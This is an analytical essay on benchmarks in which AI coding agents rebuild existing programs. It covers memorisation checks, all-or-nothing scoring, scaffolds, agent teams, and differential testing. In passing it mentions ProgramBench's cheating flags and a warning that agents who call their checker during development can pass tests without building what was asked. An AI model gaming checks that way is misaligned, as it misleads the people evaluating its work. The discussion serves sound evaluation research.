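The successes show that models can rebuild programs without memorising them, provided that the screen detects memorisation reliably. Other benchmarks show that reliable detection is difficult. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce blocks of code from its tasks almost word for word. Claude Opus 5 refused to recite source code in about a third of cases, so the test couldn't show whether it had memorised the code in those cases.

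A recitation test can also suggest memorisation where there is none. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models reproduced 1.7% to 9.7% of the blocks, but they did about as well on code that developers added to the same repositories after the models' training data ended. They presumably guessed this newer code from its surroundings. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the blocks and Claude Fable 5 15.1%, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* concludes that these two models had memorised code from the repositories.

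Different methods of checking for recall can also give very different results on the same runs. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents rebuilt three AI tools for biology, from either a full research paper or only its abstract. A model judge reviewed the records of the runs and flagged possible recall in 17 of 24 attempts at the oldest tool, PMPNN, but in only 7 of 48 attempts at the other two. The researchers also searched for stretches of at least 25 tokens that matched PMPNN's original code, and the highest average for any model and condition was only 6.3% of the code. The judge flagged slightly more runs when the agent had the full paper, so some of the flagged details may have come from the paper rather than from training.

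The failures on flagged programs are weaker evidence, because those programs may have been harder. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that every model failed on the most complex tasks. Suppose that memorisation raises the chance of success from 70% to 90% for small programs and from 5% to 25% for large ones. If all the flagged programs were large and all the others small, models would solve 25% of the flagged programs and 70% of the rest. Memorisation would then appear useless or even harmful, although it helped on the flagged programs. A fair comparison needs flagged and unflagged programs of similar difficulty.

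### Does copied code lead to higher scores?

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, give more detailed evidence from 186 tasks in which agents build software from a written specification. The agents have neither the original program nor internet access. The researchers took every run of 12 consecutive tokens in an agent's code and calculated what share of these runs also appeared in the original project:

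overlap = matching runs / all runs in the agent's code

Eight of the 13 models had no task with an overlap above 50%. Three Claude models had many:

| Model | Tasks above 50% overlap | Tasks above 75% overlap | Difference in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |

The last column compares the solve rate for tasks with more than 50% overlap to the rate for the rest. Ding and colleagues conclude that a lot of shared code is far from a guarantee of success. This is right, but the groups are too small to rule out a considerable advantage from shared code. If we treat each task as an independent trial, the difference for Opus 5 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The tasks in the two groups may also differ in difficulty, as in MirrorCode.

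We can still estimate how much the copied code could affect the overall score. Opus 5 solved 67.7% of all tasks on average, which implies that it solved about 19 of the 25 with high overlap. If it had failed all 19 without its memory, its score would be about ten points lower. Even on this extreme assumption, most of its successes came from tasks where it copied less than half of the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also found no measurable advantage on memorised repositories for any model that had memorised at least ten.

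These results make Epoch AI's conclusion more plausible, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the overlap measure only detects copied text. Renaming a variable breaks every run of matching text that contains it, so a model could remember the design of a whole program and still have a low overlap. Second, memory may help more in ProgramBench than in *E2E-SWE*. The specifications in *E2E-SWE* contain all the behaviour that the tests check, apart from standard conventions, so a model that remembers the original learns little about what to build. In ProgramBench, it could also recall quirks and rare options that it would otherwise have to discover.

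### Requiring a different language

Another approach is to prevent the agent from using the original program's language. A model that remembers a Rust program can't copy it verbatim if the candidate has to be in Python. Yang and colleagues tried this in ProgramBench, expecting it to stop models from reciting source code.

Under the rule, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other models' scores hardly changed. These results could mean that the two Claude models had relied on memory and the GPT models had not, but the rule also changes how well the language suits the model and the task. Python's share of all runs rose from 36% to 51%. Python programs tend to be short, which may suit a model like GPT-5.4 that writes nearly all its code in a single turn. If a change of language can raise the GPT scores, it can also lower the Claude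 scores, even if memory played no part.

There is also some evidence that recitation doesn't explain Opus 4.6's ProgramBench results. In *E2E-SWE*, its highest overlap on any task was 33%, far below that of the later Claude models. A model that recited whole programs in ProgramBench would probably have done so in *E2E-SWE* too, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the programs were different.

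Without the rule, agents already chose a different language from the original's in half of the runs, so the rule required a switch only in the other half. If a model's average score fell by three points and half of its runs had to switch, the effect on those runs would be about six points. Comparing only those runs would be more informative than comparing averages over all 200 tasks.

### Go and Ada

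MirrorCode's leaderboard allows a similar comparison because each agent writes every program in two languages, generally Go and Ada. The original gotree, for example, is written in Go, so a model could reproduce parts of it from memory for the Go version but would have to translate them for the Ada version. Models have also been trained on far less Ada code, so they are less likely to have memorized an existing Ada version of it.

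If a model does much worse in Ada, this could be because it can no longer reproduce the original from memory or because it isn't very good at Ada. A small difference would show that the model's success doesn't depend on writing in a familiar language, and that it isn't just reproducing files from memory.

However, a small difference would not rule out that the model remembers the original's logic and translates it. In RepoMod-Bench, agents using models from late 2025 could read the complete source code, and they passed most tests on small projects but few on large ones. A model that remembered a small program well could therefore do well in Ada without working out much of the program's behaviour, but even perfect memory of a large program would leave a lot of work.

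The leaderboard also has too few attempts to measure small differences precisely. With 15 programs and three attempts at each, a model makes 45 attempts per language, so each success adds 2.2 percentage points. A three-point gap between Go and Ada would be a difference of one or two successes. The June 2026 evaluation used all six languages on the Small and Medium programs, which gives more comparisons for each of those programs but not for the Large ones.

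### Private targets

Epoch AI keeps three of MirrorCode's 25 programs private. This keeps their tests and example inputs out of public datasets and stops developers from training a model on those tasks, deliberately or by accident. Later models may train on earlier agents' solutions to the 22 public programs if people post them online.

Keeping a task private protects against training on the benchmark, but not against training on the original program. Epoch AI describes MirrorCode's tasks in general as rebuilding open-source programs, so the three private targets probably have public source code too. A model could have memorised that code without anyone knowing that the program would become part of a benchmark.

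They could still reveal the first problem if a model did much better on public targets than on private ones of similar difficulty. But the leaderboard includes only two private programs, so a difference could easily arise because those two are unusually easy or hard.

### New and altered programs

A program written after a model's training cutoff would be a much stronger test. The model could not have memorised the program's source code or manual, but could still use its general knowledge. A benchmark builder could estimate how much memorisation contributes by comparing results on new programs with results on older ones of similar size and kind.

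Neither ProgramBench nor MirrorCode limits its targets to programs newer than the models' training data. The youngest repository in ProgramBench was 0.3 years old when Yang and colleagues compiled their statistics, so it may be newer than the training data of some of the models they tested, but one program is not enough for a comparison. Other kinds of coding benchmark have the same problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, only one of 4,404 tasks was newer than the earliest training cutoff among the models compared. The paper used newer code only as a baseline for its recitation test.

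A useful comparison of old and new programs would need many of each. If models solved about half of the tasks, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points with 20 programs of each kind, and about 14 points with 100. ProgramBench's largely automatic method could produce that many tasks, since the agent's work costs at most $9 per task. The builder would have to check that the new programs weren't copies or rewrites of older ones, and replace them as newer models train on more recent code.

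Altering an existing program might be easier. A benchmark builder could change the `tally` program so that it sorts ties by word length, then compile it and use its outputs as the correct answers. An agent could notice the change by studying the altered program, but would fail if it recited the original from memory.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Memorize or Generalize?*, tried something similar with short programming exercises. They had GPT-4o change the logic of each solution and then edit the exercise as little as possible to match. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, solved 61.5% of the original exercises but 44.2% of the altered ones. When the researchers reworded the exercises without changing their logic, it solved 62.8%.

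The changes may have made some exercises harder, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly better on the altered versions, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The builder would have to change many behaviours in a full program, because an agent that remembered the original could otherwise reuse most of its code and correct the few differences.

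## From test results to a score

Grading produces a list of passed and failed tests for each candidate program. A benchmark combines these lists into one score per model. The same lists can give a score near zero or near 100%, depending on the rule used to combine them.

### Three measures

ProgramBench has three measures. The simplest is the share of tests a candidate program passes. A task counts as almost resolved if the candidate passes at least 95% of its tests. It counts as resolved if the candidate passes all of them and the run has no cheating flag. Yang and colleagues treat the resolved rate as the main result. MirrorCode also requires every test to pass.

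The share of tests passed gives credit for unfinished work, but it depends on how many tests cover each feature. Suppose a version of `tally` mishandles accented letters. It scores 99.9% if one of 770 tests contains an accent, but 87% if 100 of them do. Yang and colleagues accept that this measure does not reliably track how much of a program works, and they recommend it only for comparing models.

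ProgramBench calculates the share of tests passed separately for each task, so each task has a weight of 0.5% in an average over tasks. If it pooled all the tests instead, the task with the largest suite (14,645 tests, about 6% of the total) would count as much as 19 tasks of median size.

A candidate can count as "almost resolved" despite failing as many as 38 tests in the median suite of 770, or 732 in the largest suite. The failed tests could check obscure error messages, or they could be all the tests of one important feature, so the label may overstate how close the candidate is to success.

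### When every test must pass

A rule that every test must pass avoids having to decide which failures are acceptable. It is also extremely sensitive to small error rates. If a program passes each test independently with probability q, its chance of passing all 770 tests in the median suite is q^770:

| Chance of passing each test | Chance of passing all 770 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 46% |
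| 99.99% | 93% |

Increasing the chance of passing each test from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the average share of tests passed, but it raises the chance of passing all of them from about 1 in 2,300 to almost one in two. A model's resolved rate can therefore stay at zero for a long time while the model improves, then rise very quickly.

The rule is also stricter for programs with more tests. A candidate with a 99.9% chance of passing each test has an 80% chance of passing all 224 tests in ProgramBench's smallest suite, and practically no chance of passing every test in the largest. If the builders doubled the median suite to 1,540 tests to catch more faults, the same candidate's chance of a full pass would fall from 46% to 21%.

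Real failures are not independent, however. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by GPT-5.5 to rebuild gomplate, a tool for filling in text templates, with a large library of functions arranged in groups. The agent read the full list of groups on its fourth turn but did not mention six of them again over the next 25 turns, and the finished program lacked all six. This omission caused 126 tests to fail. In another attempt at gomplate, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gave one function the wrong argument types and failed 25 of that function's 43 tests.

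Clustering makes a full pass more likely for a given average. Suppose the 770 tests form 77 groups of ten, and each group passes or fails as a whole, with a 99% chance of passing. The candidate still passes 99% of the tests on average, but its chance of passing them all is 0.99^77, or 46%, instead of 0.04%. The average share of tests passed is therefore not enough to work out a model's resolved rate.

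The number of failed tests is a poor guide to the work that remains. Adding gomplate's six missing groups would take a lot of code, but correcting the argument types of one function might take a few lines and make 25 more tests pass. A single failure caused by an odd rounding rule could take longer to fix than either.

### One failure in 2,001 tests

MirrorCode's gotree run shows how much the choice of measure matters. The best AI versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests (99.95%). That would count as almost resolved on ProgramBench, but it is a failure under MirrorCode's own rule. Epoch AI writes in the main text that Opus 4.7 "solved it" and in a footnote that the best versions do not strictly solve the task.

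The failed test covers an edge case in a gotree command for changing date annotations, and most users would probably never notice the bug. But the all-or-nothing rule gives this run the same score as an attempt that doesn't compile. By the same arithmetic as before, a program that fails an average of one test in 2,001 would have a 37% chance of a perfect result, so a few attempts of the same quality could easily include both successes and failures.

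One proposal is to weight tests by importance:

weighted score = weights of the passed tests / weights of all tests

The weights could reflect how often people use each feature, so a rarely used date command would count for very little. But the score depends heavily on the choice of weights. If each of gotree's 40 or so commands counted equally and the date command had ten tests, failing one of those tests would lower the score by 0.25 percentage points, five times as much as if every test counted equally.

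Someone also has to set the weights. Few command-line tools have usage records, and a rarely used feature, such as the command that restores a damaged database, can still be important. A language model could assign the weights with little human effort, though its judgements would need checking. A simpler version would divide the tests into essential and minor ones and require a candidate to pass every essential test. The builders would have to divide the tests before seeing any results, so that they couldn't reclassify tests the best models had failed.

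### Why one benchmark reported 0% and the other 56%

In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested resolved any of ProgramBench's 200 tasks. A month later, The Decoder reported MirrorCode solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Both experiments included Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so better models in the MirrorCode test can't be the only reason for the gap.

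Part of the contrast between Clark's results and ProgramBench's comes from how people describe them. Clark counts a program as rebuilt if at least one run succeeded, which gives 17 programs out of 25. Each program was tried with several models and in up to six languages, so a model can fail most of its runs and the program will still count. If a run has a 20% chance of success, six independent runs produce at least one success 74% of the time. The 56% for Opus 4.7 is a fairer comparison with ProgramBench's 0%, which comes from one run per task.

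The setups also differ in several ways at once:

| | ProgramBench, May 2026 | MirrorCode, June 2026 | MirrorCode leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 | 15 (Medium and Large) |
| Limit per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens, except on Large programs | 10 billion tokens and 7 days |
| Visible tests | None | About two thirds | About two thirds |
| Scaffold | Shell commands only | Shell, file editor, test tool | Shell, file editor, test tool |

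Larger programs are harder within each benchmark, and The Decoder reports that no model rebuilt any of MirrorCode's Large ones. But size can't explain the whole gap, because the median ProgramBench program is only about half as long as gotree, and none of the nine models passed every test even on the smallest programs.

An agent that left out six groups of functions in gomplate would see many failures if it had visible tests, and could go back to fix them. In ProgramBench the tests are hidden, so the agent has to notice the omission by itself. This probably matters a lot, because a single discovery can make many failing tests pass.

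**Scaffold.** Yang and colleagues chose a minimal scaffold so that the results would depend mainly on the model. Epoch AI also describes its scaffold as simple, but that scaffold condenses the record of earlier work, and an agent could hardly work for days without a similar feature.

Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task. The gotree run cost $251, about 66 times as much, and its 14 hours would have exceeded ProgramBench's six-hour limit. MirrorCode's 19-day run would exceed even the current leaderboard's seven-day limit.

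However, raising ProgramBench's limits alone would have changed little, because agents ended 98.1% of the runs voluntarily. Of the runs that ran out of time, 29 were by Claude Opus 4.6 and five by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yang and colleagues correctly conclude that the limits did not artificially hold the models back, but more work, such as revising the code, might still have helped. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 model calls per task, at a cost of $0.33, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it.

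Higher spending does not always accompany better results. Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per task, seven times as much as Opus 4.7, but it almost resolved 1.6% of tasks, while Opus 4.7 almost resolved 3.0%. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what happens when one model works for longer.

Unfair tests may also have lowered ProgramBench's scores, but a few per task can't account for most of the gap. According to The Decoder, failed MirrorCode attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 failed more than 5% of the tests on 97% of the tasks. Most of its programs would still have been well short of complete if a handful of tests had been removed from each suite.

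Researchers have tested only some of these explanations separately. Yang and colleagues varied the programming language, which had small effects in both directions, and varied internet access to study cheating. Later researchers changed the scaffold and the amount of work on ProgramBench, which had larger effects. None of these experiments gave ProgramBench agents some of the tests, although access to tests is perhaps the most important difference between the benchmarks.

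Researchers could separate the two causes with a fairly simple experiment. They could run one model on the same ProgramBench tasks with and without visible tests, each under a short and a long budget. The score would have to come from tests that stayed hidden in all four conditions. If visible tests helped only with the long budget, the effect of each cause would depend on the other.

### Making the agent explore and revise

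Chen and colleagues tested whether agents do better if they study the reference program before writing code. A first agent runs the program on unusual inputs, combinations of options and deliberate errors, then writes a specification under six headings, including output format, error patterns and edge cases. A second agent uses this specification, the documents and the reference program to write the candidate program.

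They tested this on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with four models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Test pass rates improved by 6.9% to 21.3% compared with the same models in mini-SWE-agent. The agents also explored more of the reference program, and the second agent started writing code earlier and kept writing for longer.

The written specification could plausibly explain the improvement, since it would have reminded the agent of gomplate's six forgotten groups. But the first agent has its own allowance of 1,000 turns and six hours, so the method also permits more work. Isolating the specification's effect would require comparing the method with a single agent that did the same amount of work.

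In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues go further and divide the job into three stages:

1. **Analysis.** An analyst studies the documents and the reference program and records its findings. It can't edit the code.
2. **Implementation.** An implementer writes the candidate program from these findings, without access to the reference program.
3. **Review.** The analyst runs both programs, looks for differences, and writes a list of corrections for the implementer. It still can't edit the code.

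Implementation and review then alternate for a fixed number of rounds. This prevents an agent from submitting its first version and stopping, which was common in the original ProgramBench experiments. After each implementation round, the system compiles the code from a clean copy. If this and further attempts fail, the system returns to the last version that worked.

The review stage is a form of differential testing, in which the tester runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for differences. This stage gives the agent some of what MirrorCode's visible tests provide, but the analyst has to think of the inputs.

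Yang, Bao and colleagues tested the workflow on ProgramBench with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned the model by training it further on records of agents working in ProgramGym's environments.

| | Ordinary model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the staged workflow | 34.87% of tests | 42.84% |
| With the staged workflow | 55.71% | 56.25% |

The workflow added 20.8 percentage points to the ordinary model's score, while fine-tuning alone added 8.0. Fine-tuning added only 0.5 points when combined with the workflow, possibly because it mostly taught the model habits that the workflow imposes anyway, such as exploring before it writes. The training programs came from repositories not in existing code benchmarks, so the 8-point gain is unlikely to come from training on ProgramBench's own tasks.

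Yang, Bao and colleagues point out that both scores with the workflow are higher than Claude Opus 4.7's. This is impressive for a 27-billion-parameter model, but it isn't evidence that Qwen is better at programming if Opus had only one session to explore, write and check its work. The same workflow might well raise Opus's score too.

Such results make a ProgramBench score hard to interpret without the name of the scaffold. The 20.8 points came from organising the same model's work differently. A company that reports a high score with its own scaffold may have a better model, a better workflow, or both.

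### Teams of agents

Another way to use more computing power is to have several agents work as a team. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had a lead agent divide a task among workers and combine their results. Most of the experiments used three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol is the strongest, and Luna is much cheaper.

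Teams did better than single agents on ProgramBench but cost three to seven times as much. The gains were largest on easy tasks. A single Sol agent used about 19 to 22 tool calls per task, while teams used 44 to 140, so part of the advantage probably comes from simply doing more work.

To find where the extra money was best spent, Samway and colleagues compared teams whose workers helped with only one stage. They measured efficiency as

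η = (R_team − R_solo) / (C_team − C_solo)

where R is the average score and C is the total cost. They express η in points per additional $100. Teams that used workers only for planning, which includes exploring the reference program, gained 3.8 points per $100. No other arrangement gained more than 2.4. The planning teams also matched the score of teams that used workers at every stage, at half the cost.

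Cheaper workers can be enough for planning. A Sol lead with Luna planners achieved 47.5% of the improvement of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the additional cost. But when Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone. Beyond four workers, adding programmers or testers helped little, while adding planners continued to help. One 17-agent team with cheap workers came within 1.4 points of a strong five-agent team and cost 70% less.

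Poor coordination can also waste the extra effort. A lead agent that could keep working while its workers ran, and had few instructions about when to wait, scored about six points lower than one that had to wait. It often used incomplete findings or submitted before the workers finished. Telling it to collect every report first removed the gap.

Samway and colleagues also tried teams on the smaller set of Commit0 libraries, where the agent starts with the file layout and empty functions. Workers were most useful there for writing code. The difference supports the idea that ProgramBench agents lose many points because they don't learn enough about the reference program. MirrorCode's visible tests reduce this problem, so they are probably one reason for its higher scores. The evidence is indirect, though, because extra planners also give advice on how to build the program, which tests don't.

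All three studies mainly report scores for partial success. Raising an average from 35% to 56% of tests is a large improvement, but it could come entirely from programs that remain unfinished. A program counts as resolved only if it passes every test, so the resolved rate can stay near zero even when the average is much higher.

### Scores since May 2026

ProgramBench's 0% result lasted about a week. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, then announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at both its "high" and "xhigh" reasoning-effort settings, once in C and once in Python. On 13 May, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed GPT-5.5 at xhigh with 0.5% of tasks resolved and 13.5% almost resolved.

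With 200 tasks, these percentages correspond to one and 27 programs. Opus 4.7's 3.0% in the original experiments was six programs. Some of the increase may come from the reasoning setting, because the original experiments used each company's defaults. But Lieret found that GPT-5.5 at xhigh did significantly better than Opus 4.7 at the same setting, so the setting probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

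Progress since then appears to have been very fast. An aggregator's copy of the leaderboard dated 22 October 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5 with an almost-resolved rate of 70.5%, or 141 of the 200 tasks. This second-hand figure needs to be confirmed on the benchmark's own page. It is plausible because the best agents in TestSuiteBench passed about 92% of the tests for many of the same programs, although they worked from a detailed specification.

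An almost-resolved rate of 70.5% is only an upper limit on the share of tasks fully resolved. In May, GPT-5.5 fully resolved only one of its 27 almost-resolved tasks. At the same ratio, Opus 5.5 would have about five full solves, but there is no good reason to expect that ratio to hold, because the share of programs with no failures can rise steeply as programs get close to passing every test.

Comparing MirrorCode scores over time requires care because Epoch AI uses different rules for its leaderboard than for the June evaluation. The 56% for Opus 4.7 seems to come from the June evaluation, since The Decoder also describes results on the Small programs, which the leaderboard omits. Leaving out those programs would tend to lower the scores, but the leaderboard also allows ten times as many tokens on the Medium programs, which could raise them. A model that scored 56% on the leaderboard would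 therefore not necessarily be equal to Opus 4.7 in June.

A model's leaderboard score is based on 90 attempts, six at each of 15 programs. If a model solved half of them and the attempts were independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) would be about 5 percentage points. But attempts at the same program tend to succeed or fail together. If all six always had the same result, there would be only 15 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 13 points. The actual standard error is between these two values, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better. ProgramBench has 200 tasks, which gives a smaller standard error of about 3 points for a score of 70.5%.

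The Decoder also reports Epoch AI's estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode, mostly by solving simple programs such as a calendar. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost about a third as much as Opus 4.1. Epoch AI describes MirrorCode as "not fully solved", and the June models fell furthest short on the Large programs.

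## Checks that go further than the benchmark's tests

A candidate that passes every test may still differ from the reference program in ways that a user quickly finds. A tester can look for these differences first by generating new inputs, using the candidate for real work, or having a second model search for them. The tester can also try to prove that none exist.

### Differential testing with generated inputs

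In the ProgramGym workflow, an agent chooses inputs and runs both programs on them. A script can do this with far more inputs, limited only by computing time.

Take the version of `tally` that converts only the letters A to Z to lower case. It passed because all the test files were in plain English. A tester could find the fault in three steps:

1. **Generate.** A script writes a file of 1,000 words, drawn at random from word lists in several languages, with random capitals and line breaks.
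2. **Compare.** The script runs both programs on the file and compares the printed text and exit codes. If they match, it writes another file.
3. **Reduce.** When the outputs differ, the script deletes half of the file and runs both programs again. It keeps whichever half still produces a difference and repeats the process.

Halving the file about ten times leaves a single word, such as "École", and removing letters leaves only "É". The reference program prints `é 1` and the candidate prints `É 1`, which shows that the candidate doesn't convert "É" to lowercase. If running both programs takes 20 milliseconds, one processor can compare them on 4.3 million files a day. A day of testing would then have about a 99% chance of catching a fault that affects one generated file in a million.

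The method is less useful for the version of `tally` that puts ties in alphabetical order. Nearly every file of 1,000 words contains ties, so the programs' outputs would differ almost every time, and other faults would be hard to notice. *SmartOracle* (2026) describes this as the method's critical difficulty. Someone has to decide whether each difference is a real bug, undefined behaviour (where the rules of a programming language allow any result), or something the specification permits. For `tally`, the tester could put tied lines in the same order in both outputs before comparing them. This is also normalisation, but the tester can look at an actual difference before deciding to ignore it.

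Differential testing became an established way to test compilers, which translate source code into programs a computer can run. McKeeman described it in *Differential Testing for Software* in 1998. C has several compilers, so a tester can compile the same program with two of them and compare what the compiled versions print. Regehr (2026), whose research group built the random program generators Csmith and YARPGen, says each has found many hundreds of compiler defects.

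*WFDB-x* (2026) rebuilt a package of C programs for physiological recordings in seven programming languages and also used this method to check the new versions. A script generated random recordings, ran a randomly chosen tool with random options, and compared the results with those of the original. The developers examined every difference. They found that the new code was at fault when only some of the seven versions disagreed with the original, and that the C code was at fault when all seven agreed with each other but not with the original. The C code sometimes read uninitialized or freed memory. A benchmark that treats the original's output as correct could include tests that expect the results of such bugs.

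The main weakness is that the generator may never produce the inputs that expose a fault. If the word lists for `tally` contained no accented letters, no number of generated files would reveal the fault. Coverage guidance helps by favouring inputs that reach code no earlier input has reached. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) recommends applying it to all the programs being compared. This would address a weakness of ProgramBench's test suites, whose builders measured coverage only in the reference program. Once an agent has submitted its program, the tester can measure coverage there too.

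*DIFUZZI* (2026) reports that the method revealed differences that existing tests had missed in code rewritten by language models, but that setting it up took a lot of manual work. Agents can now do much of this work. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes using Codex and Claude to test ptxas, part of Nvidia's compiler for graphics chips. The author expected a handful of bugs after a few weeks, but three days of testing produced 40 programs that ptxas compiled incorrectly, although some of the errors probably had the same cause.

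Such faults may not matter in practice. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) describe a long-running dispute in which some researchers regard any incorrect compilation as a "ticking bomb" and others doubt that bugs found with random programs are worth fixing. The same doubt applies to reimplementations, since a random combination of six options may reveal a real difference that no user would encounter.

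### Putting the program to real use

A tester can avoid this objection by replacing the original with the candidate and checking whether software that depends on the original still works. A script that uses only the ten most common words in a book will probably work with either version of `tally`, unless a tie affects which word comes tenth. Important features also tend to get more testing, because more software uses them.

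*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) shows how much further checks can add to ordinary tests. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to rebuild ten Linux utilities in C: `cat`, `dash`, `dc`, `grep`, `less`, `make`, `ptx`, `strings`, `tac` and `tnftp`. The originals range from about 1,000 to 17,500 lines of code. The agents worked from the manuals and could also use a project's public tests if it had any. They could not read or run the originals, but a human operator could run them to settle an ambiguity. Each rebuilt program had to do what its manual described, but its output didn't have to be identical to the original's.

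The agents first turned the manual into a checklist and a set of tests. They then designed and wrote the program. Other agents audited it, first against the manual and then for security problems. The program could go back for repairs after each audit.

`make` decides which parts of a software project need rebuilding and runs the necessary commands. The reimplementation passed all its agent-written tests and went through more than 20 audits against the manual, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found this when they tried to build the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL, SQLite and FFmpeg. Adding the missing features took about another week.

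The tests for `less`, which displays text one screen at a time, had a similar weakness. The agents' version accepted 11 options that had no effect, yet it passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests, and the defect remained after four audits. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. As with `make`, the agents had written both the program and its tests from the same manual, so the same misunderstanding or omission could affect both.

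Shafique and colleagues also ran the finished programs and the originals on 4,280 test cases of random data, about 12 gigabytes in total, and then tested them with AFL++, which uses code coverage to guide its choice of inputs. They found 19 distinct failures in the originals and five in the new versions. Both crashes in the new versions came from existing libraries.

Shafique and colleagues conclude that the new programs were typically as reliable as the originals, and often more so. But they counted only crashes and hangs (when a program stops responding), so a program that always printed the wrong answer could still get a perfect result. A new program can even do better by lacking a feature. The original shell `dash` crashed on a strange nested command, which the new version avoided by rejecting the syntax. The new `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, avoided one crash because it doesn't use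 the computer's language settings, but it silently discards accented letters that a user types at its prompt. If they had compared outputs, both would have counted as differences from the originals.

Real use played a larger part in testing a C compiler that agents wrote in early 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for three types of processor. It also passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

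You can't tell from a broken kernel which of its thousands of files caused the problem. Carlini therefore compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new one. If the kernel worked, the problem was outside that selection. If it failed, the agents switched some of the selected files to GCC and tried again, until they found the one that caused the failure. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents had to search for those too. Reducing a text file for `tally` works in much the same way, with words instead of source files.

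The kernel check still missed basic faults. According to a report that Regehr cites, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith and five of 101 from YARPGen. He reduced one failure to a program of a few lines that divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The correct answer is 1,119,164,001, but the number being divided is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so a compiler that confuses signed and unsigned numbers can treat it as −937,475,291. Several of the faults he found involved this confusion. Ordinary C code probably mixes signed and unsigned numbers much less often than the random programs do.

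Fixing the compiler took less work than these failure rates suggest. Regehr gave the reduced programs to OpenAI's Codex, which fixed 11 bugs. After that, about 200,000 more programs from each generator produced no errors. So the agents had built more than a compiler for the kernel. But Csmith and YARPGen use only part of the C language, and Regehr is sure that more bugs remain in the rest.

The agents had also used the test suites and the kernel build as feedback while they worked. *Building to the Test* warns that when an agent can call its checker during development, a passing score doesn't show that it built what was asked for. The random programs were closer to held-out tests, so their results are better evidence of how the compiler handles unfamiliar code. The kernel check also relied partly on GCC, which compiled the code for the first stage of booting on ordinary PC processors. The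 demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program.

Replacing software that people already use is an even broader test. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, the widely used program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000. Unlike an agent in ProgramBench, they could read the original source code.

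Bun's existing tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on either version. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million checks. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that released the same memory twice. Sumner merged the new version only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

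The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions. In one, the Rust code put a necessary action inside a debugging check, which the compiler removes from release versions. This broke automatic page updates in some React projects. In another, a temporary value left in the code reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the limit.

The new Bun has been part of Anthropic's Claude Code since June 2026. Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun's version number in his own copy, which supports this. Sumner writes that Claude Code started faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the change. This is good evidence about the features Claude Code needs, but weaker evidence about the rest of Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and his count of 19 regressions includes only those found by July. After the merge,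 the team also began continuous random testing of Bun's parsers, which read source code and configuration files. This had led to around 15 proposed fixes after 100 billion runs.

To check a reimplementation through real use, a benchmark's builder needs software that depends on the original program. Such software is easy to find for `make` but not for cmatrix, which displays an animation of falling characters. Each program also needs its own setup, and a failure can take days to trace. The method would suit a few important programs better than all 200 in ProgramBench.

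### An adversarial tester

A second model can also read the source code of both programs and search for an input that makes them behave differently. For `tally`, it might find that the candidate converts only A to Z and try "É" straight away. It could also discover seqtk's undocumented commands in the source code. The grader runs both programs on each proposed input, so a wrong guess wastes some time but can't make the candidate fail.

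A participant in an online discussion of ProgramBench proposed that a reimplementation should pass if a fixed language model, with access to both its code and the original program's, can't construct a test that the reimplementation fails. Each time the model found such a test, the coding agent would get a limited number of attempts to repair its program. No reimplementation benchmark appears to grade programs this way yet.

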